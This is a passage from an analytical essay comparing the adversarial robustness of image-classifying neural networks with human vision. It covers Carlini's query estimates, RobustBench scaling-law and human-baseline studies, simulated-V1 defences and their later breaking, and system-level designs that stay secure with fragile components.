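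Probably none of these past adversaries were looking for small perturbations. Camouflage comes closest to a systematic search, because animals that predators overlook survive to breed, and over many generations this works like a query-based attack. But natural selection favours going unnoticed, however much an animal's appearance has to change. Magicians control where the audience looks and what it expects, and makers of illusions draw whatever produces a striking effect. None of them had a reason to keep every point of a picture within 1% of its original brightness, and before digital images they had no practical way to make thousands of such small changes independently.

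They never used an invisible pattern to make people see bananas as a crocodile, but they were not trying to, so this is no evidence for the crocodile conjecture. The record plainly counts against the claim that people withstand any deception, since camouflage and magic work. It best supports a claim between these two, that no simple and visible trick makes people consistently misidentify ordinary objects in plain view. Many people would have profited from such a trick and could have found it by trial and error.

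### Carlini's thousand queries

In *The Adversarial Mind*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz told Nicholas Carlini that he felt more robust than the models but that nobody had tried to run gradient descent on his brain. Carlini mentioned Elsayed and colleagues' experiment and suggested that people may do better with more time because they think about the context. He added that people might seem robust only because nobody has white-box access to a brain, and that they might be very easy to fool with such access, but he said he did not know.

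But he considered it an "observable fact" that people are more robust to the transfer attacks researchers use now. He estimated that it takes perhaps 1,000 queries to construct a picture that fools a network, and doubted that the same attack would fool him. He thought current models were much more brittle in this "very real way". He said that he prefers evidence to what might be true of people, and that he assumes he knows nothing about how the brain works.

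Carlini was stating an expectation, not reporting an experiment, but he is probably right. How much it would show if he were not fooled depends on q, and his guide suggests that q would be low. Carlini and colleagues wrote that attacks using only a model's final label need many more queries than those using its scores, and that black-box attacks requiring more than 100,000 queries are not unusual. They also wrote that the models that defeat gradient-free attacks are most commonly randomised ones. A person usually gives only a label, and does not always give the same one to the same picture. A network with those two properties might also withstand 1,000 queries even if it made errors on images very close to ordinary pictures.

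A fairer experiment would give the attacker only labels from the network, as with people, and would add enough randomness to make the network's answers as variable as a person's. If the attack still fooled the network within 1,000 queries but failed on people, q would be high for networks of that kind, and the comparison would be much better evidence that people are more robust.

### Security, science and everyday life

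A security claim should be discounted almost entirely unless it has a time limit. Suppose a bank relies on clerks to identify objects in customers' photographs, and failed attacks have raised the probability that the clerks are robust from 50% to 91%. There is still a 9% chance that a weakness exists, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly. Attackers' ignorance of it may protect the bank next month, but relying on that ignorance for the next ten years would be unwise.

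Unlike a fixed program, people can learn from an attack. Several forum participants pointed out that a Go professional who lost to a bizarre strategy would remember it and probably not fall for it twice. Similarly, clerks who learned about a successful attack could become suspicious of similar pictures. But they would first have to discover that they had been fooled, and KataGo's training against known attacks shows that learning to resist one trick may not protect against a close variant.

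How far to discount a scientific comparison depends on what researchers conclude from it. The finding that people and networks respond differently to the same altered pictures needs no discount. Wichmann and Geirhos use it to argue that current networks are inadequate models of human vision, and this argument would still hold if people turned out to have adversarial examples of their own.

A heavy discount does apply to the claim that people have fewer errors close to ordinary pictures. If an illusion designed for people failed to fool a network, that would not prove the network was robust. A fair comparison requires attacks with a similar q for people and networks.

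Claims that people see robustly in everyday conditions need hardly any discount, because nobody picks the weather, lighting or viewing angle to cause mistakes. Experimenters can sample these conditions without searching for a worst case. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a test in which networks that correctly classified 70% to 80% of standard photographs mostly scored below 20% on objects seen from slightly unusual viewpoints. People could easily recognise the objects in the published examples. Networks have caught up on some other everyday problems. In a 2021 comparison using more than 85,000 human trials, networks trained on at least 14 million pictures came close to people on distorted images, and two did better overall.

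People also rarely have to identify an object from a single picture. Carlini remarked in the interview that an animal that walked in looking and behaving like a cat is still a cat a moment later, even if one glimpse suggests otherwise. Such context makes everyday recognition more reliable than experiments with single photographs can show.

The everyday claim that human perception is robust becomes a security claim once someone starts optimising what people see. Sohl-Dickstein said in his talk that he sometimes scrolls through Twitter for two hours and then wonders what he has been doing, even though its algorithm only rearranges existing posts. The algorithm influences how he spends his time without making him misidentify anything, so his experience is little evidence about whether small perturbations can fool people. But a system that can test many versions of a picture on millions of users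 can make far more queries than any vision laboratory, and people's past success with ordinary scenes is weak evidence that they would withstand pictures optimised this way.

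## Should machines be built to match human robustness?

Engineers who want more robust machine vision often use human vision as their standard. This may be a mistake, because nobody knows how well people would withstand a well-informed attacker, but that depends on what the engineers are trying to match.

### Three possible targets

Engineers can aim for a network that gives altered pictures the same labels people do, or for one that reaches a human level of robustness, such as a person's accuracy on pictures attacked within a fixed budget. They can also copy mechanisms from the brain's visual system and hope that these make the network robust.

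The obscurity objection hardly affects the aim of matching people's labels. If ten people call an altered picture a horse and a network calls it a frog, the network has failed to match them, even if some other picture would fool all ten. This aim makes sense where the user wants human judgement, as with road signs designed for human drivers, but less sense for a medical scan, where the network should find a tumour even if doctors overlook it. The objection becomes relevant when engineers guess at labels for pictures that nobody has looked at, as they do in adversarial training, which gives each attacked picture the label of the original.

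The goal of matching human robustness suffers most from our not knowing how robust people are. Attacks have given only upper bounds, so engineers who aimed for one of these bounds might be seeking far more robustness than people have. The result might be worth having, but they could not cite the brain as proof that it is possible.

The objection removes one reason to copy the brain's mechanisms, which is the belief that they are known to make people robust. But engineers can attack their own copy with full knowledge of how it works. If the copy withstands these attacks, it is useful whether or not people are robust.

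### A human score on a benchmark

Researchers compare robust networks on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses the AutoAttack set of attacks. Its test with the most entries uses the small CIFAR-10 pictures and an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why the best score on this test was still only 71%. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted a formula to the results. In its simplest form, it is

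loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. Larger networks and more pictures shrink the first two terms towards zero, but E remains, so the formula implies that accuracy under attack levels off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to choose a more efficient combination of network size and training data, and raised the record to 73.71%. They estimated that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

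Their figure for the human level came from three members of the research team. The three looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that the best network had got wrong, and named about 64% of them correctly on average. The researchers assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right, since the network had:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%

This is close to the limit that the formula predicts for networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues took the match as evidence that the limit is real. But the human and network scores measure different things. The attack used the network's gradients to find pictures that would fool the network, and people then looked at the same pictures. For people this was a transfer attack, and Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not represent how people would perform if they were attacked directly. An attack designed for people would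 presumably lower their score.

The figure also depends on the network used to design the pictures. Gaziv and colleagues' participants withstood perturbations designed on an ordinary network but not those designed on an adversarially trained one. If the three raters had seen pictures designed to fool an ordinary network, they might have scored well above 90% with the same eyesight.

Some of their errors also had nothing to do with the attack. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which implies an accuracy of 85% to 89% on the originals, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or percentage points. They therefore made at least 30% as many errors on the originals as on the attacked pictures.

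Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked pictures as invalid because the three people and GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images, mostly failed to recognise the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The researchers proposed removing invalid pictures from the benchmark, which would raise the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Removing them is sensible if the aim is to match people's labels, because a network should not be marked wrong for giving the same answer as people. But it is a circular way to measure human robustness, because it removes many of the pictures that people got wrong.

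Scores have risen little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has an accuracy of 75.28% under attack, and that no entry is more recent than 2024. That network classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, where the budget is 4 levels, the ten most robust networks average 77.9% on unaltered photographs, 13 points below the best ordinary network. A designer who chooses a robust network therefore accepts more errors on unaltered pictures in return for fewer under attack.

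### Robust networks that disagree with people

Accuracy under attack might still be a useful target if the networks that scored highest also saw more like people. Reznik and colleagues tested this with their pictures that divided pairs of robust networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% across the four networks they used to find the pictures. If the categories were "lion" and "race car", the search tried to minimise

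loss = −log P₁(lion) − log P₂(race car)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The loss is about 0.02 if both probabilities are 0.99, but about 4.6 if one of them is only 0.01. The search adjusted the inputs of an image-generating network instead of individual pixels, so the pictures contained object-like forms and not just noise.

The researchers used six pairs of networks, and there were 56 ways to assign two of the eight categories to a pair. They kept three pictures for each combination, 1,008 in all. Each of the 60 participants chose between the two categories for 168 pictures, so ten people judged each picture. The table compares how well networks and other people predicted an individual's answers.

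| Predictor | Pictures | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those designed using it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants | The same pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Those designed using the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| Another participant, on average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

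Guessing would give 50%. The four networks had to average about that on the pictures that targeted them, but any one of them could have done much better. In a simulation where one network's judgements matched people's, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. None of the real networks stood out like this. Ambiguous pictures do not explain the result, because the networks agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even on pictures that all ten viewers labelled alike.

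Among the 17 further networks, those with higher accuracy under attack did not match people's answers significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues concluded that further gains on the leaderboard should not be expected, by themselves, to make networks categorize pictures as people do. All 17 came from near the top of the leaderboard, so they may have been too similar to reveal a modest relationship. They also cite an earlier experiment with smaller pictures, in which people tended to side with robust networks over ordinary ones. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network somewhat closer to human vision, but a robustness score is a poor proxy for how close it is. This training constrains a network's answers only near the training photographs, and elsewhere its category boundaries can be quite different from people's.

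The experiment also shows that evaluators who rely on transferred pictures miss some of a network's weaknesses. Each network agreed with people about two-thirds of the time on pictures aimed at other networks, but only half the time on pictures aimed at it. The participants saw no pictures aimed at them. Reznik and colleagues accept that individual people may have similar weaknesses, which remain hidden because it is so difficult to target one person.

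### Copying the visual cortex

The best-known attempt to copy a mechanism comes from Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. The researchers compared 30 networks, and the ones that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 also tended to withstand tiny perturbations better, with a correlation of 0.85.

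They then replaced the first stage of ResNet-50 with a simulated V1, whose filters respond to stripes of particular widths and angles, in proportions based on measurements from monkeys. The simulation also imitated two types of V1 cell and added random noise that grew with each cell's activity. They kept this stage fixed and trained the rest of the network as usual. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each network classified correctly.

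| Network | Unaltered | White-box attacks | Noise, blur, weather and similar damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 with simulated V1 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The simulated V1 gave almost as much protection as adversarial training and reduced ordinary accuracy much less. The researchers tested it carefully, averaging the gradient over the noise and checking that larger budgets eventually reduced accuracy to 0%. But their attacks were very small, with L-infinity budgets of a quarter of a brightness level and one level. Saving the picture in an ordinary file erases a change of a quarter of a level.

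Machiraju, Choung and colleagues later tried larger budgets in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022). They attacked four designs based on biology, including the simulated V1 and the uneven retinal sampling of Vuyyuru and colleagues. These designs roughly matched adversarially trained networks at the smallest budgets but did worse at budgets of 4 and 8 levels.

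Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, added the simulated V1 to a small network and tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. A gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 9.47%, slightly worse than guessing among the ten categories, compared with 31.49% for an adversarially trained network. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, missed many of the noisy V1 network's errors and so ranked it slightly higher, at 27.57% compared with 26.18% for the adversarially trained network.

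Su and Kempe also replaced the filters based on monkey neurons with a standard mathematical transform, followed by simple noise. One version kept 20.74% accuracy under the gradient attack and had almost the same accuracy as the simulated V1 on unaltered pictures. The network could therefore gain more robustness without matching monkey neurons in detail.

The noise in the simulated V1 helped mainly through what the later stages learned while coping with it, rather than by confusing the attacker. In Dapello and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack was 30.6 percentage points lower without any noise. But a network trained with noise kept more than half of the improvement when they switched the noise off for the attack. An attacker who knows the parameters cannot remove this learned protection by averaging over random values.

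Some other designs inspired by biology mostly made their errors harder to find. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) recreated a defence that pushes artificial neurons to the extremes of their range. A simple gradient attack left accuracy at 96.6% because the gradient was zero for nearly every picture, so the attack did not change those pictures. When they calculated the gradient using neurons with less extreme responses and used it to attack the original network, accuracy fell to 1.7%.

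*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that combines several resolutions of a picture. Attacks on it produced patterns that people could recognise, such as features of a cat when the attack was aimed at "cat". This made the defence seem more convincing, because it suggested that the network relied on the same features as people. But Zhang and colleagues still defeated it on most pictures with adaptive attacks. They concluded that arguments based on human vision can help build intuition for a defence but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

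Copying the brain has worked better against ordinary damage to pictures. Machiraju and colleagues found that three of their four designs outperformed the corresponding ordinary networks on average, although the simulated V1 did so by less than 0.1 points. A network with feedback connections correctly classified 89.5% of foggy pictures, compared with 62.3% for an adversarially trained version. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found that a simulated V1 became 8.72% less robust to damaged pictures, in relative terms, when its filters no longer followed the proportions found in real neurons. The obscurity objection does not apply to these gains, because ordinary damage such as fog is not designed to exploit a network's weaknesses.

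### What protects people but not machines

A mechanism that serves people well may have to work under much harsher conditions in a machine, because an attacker can often obtain a network's parameters. *RobustBench* gives open access to more than 80 robust networks, and Reznik and colleagues downloaded the ones they studied. A company can keep its parameters private, but someone may steal them.

A network can also be queried much more easily than a person. Reznik and colleagues did not use gradients, so their search would work on a network that an attacker can reach only through an online service, as long as the service returns probabilities. They ran 2,688 searches, each of which tried 22 pictures in each of up to 500 rounds, for a maximum of nearly 30 million pictures. A person who judged one picture a second without sleeping would need about 11 months to judge that many.

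Copies of a network are usually identical, so an attacker can experiment in private on one copy, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, and then use the successful attack against every other copy. Nobody can practise on a duplicate of another person's brain. People do share some weaknesses, as the experiments with large perturbations showed, but an attacker can't check in advance that a picture will work on a particular viewer. One advantage of machines is that their owner can replace a network once someone has broken it.

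These differences matter most for mechanisms that make errors hard to find without making them rarer. Neural noise, for example, may slow down anyone who looks for errors by experimenting on people, but the same kind of noise could be almost useless in a network, because an attacker who has the network's parameters can quickly average it out.

A copied part may also depend on parts the engineers left out. Elsayed and colleagues note that the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, and that people explore a scene by moving their eyes. A simulated V1 attached to an ordinary network has neither. If V1 makes people robust only by working with the rest of the brain, copying V1 alone will not make a machine robust.

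A machine that responded to every picture exactly as people do would share any errors people make, and attackers could calculate its gradients. They could therefore fool it more easily than they could fool people directly, and use it as a surrogate to search for pictures that fool people too. Engineers who built it might then discover that human vision is less robust than they thought.

### Secure systems with fragile parts

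In case the brain can be fooled, Elsayed and colleagues raised the alternative of designing systems that stay secure even though their components are fragile. Suppose a building admits people using a face-recognition network that attackers can fool half the time. Requiring a second network with the same failure rate to agree would reduce their success to 25% if its errors were independent. But an attacker who knows both networks can look for a picture that fools them together, as Uesato and colleagues did with a classifier and a detector.

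A better second check would be a card that contains a secret key, because it doesn't depend on the picture. If visitors need both, an attacker can't get in just by fooling the camera, and the owner can cancel a stolen card. The key meets Kerckhoffs's requirements, although the network does not. The owner can also limit the harm from a mistake, for instance by letting the camera open only the lobby. The whole-system defences for AI agents that held up in *AutoDojo* are some evidence for this approach outside vision.

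Adding a human reviewer may help less than expected. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the network and most human raters made the same mistake on about 280 of the attacked pictures. A reviewer would probably have approved many of these errors. The attack targeted only the network, and an attacker who knew about the reviewer could choose pictures likely to mislead both.

Some tasks also have no independent check. A program that filters violent photographs may have only the photograph to judge by, and a self-driving car has to react to a pedestrian before anyone can review its decision. Designers of such systems still need robust networks, but they can combine the two approaches. In Bunzel's comparison, the robust CIFAR-10 system that lost the least ordinary accuracy combined a robust classifier with a non-robust one. Its ordinary accuracy was 4.27 percentage points below that of the best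 ordinary network.

The case for secure systems holds whether or not people can be fooled, although Elsayed and colleagues presented it as depending on that. Even if human vision were perfectly robust, the best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would still fail on about a quarter of attacked pictures. Anyone who installs a network today should therefore assume that attackers can fool it. Human robustness matters more to researchers deciding whether to keep looking for better networks, because evidence that people withstand a kind of perturbation would show that some system can.

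People's labels remain useful for that research, since someone has to decide what an altered picture shows. Human robustness is much less useful as a target, and designers can base a requirement on the task instead. For a program that reads road signs, they might require that an attacker with the full model and a hand-sized sticker can make it misread no more than one stop sign in a thousand. Engineers can test a program against that requirement without knowing how well people would do.
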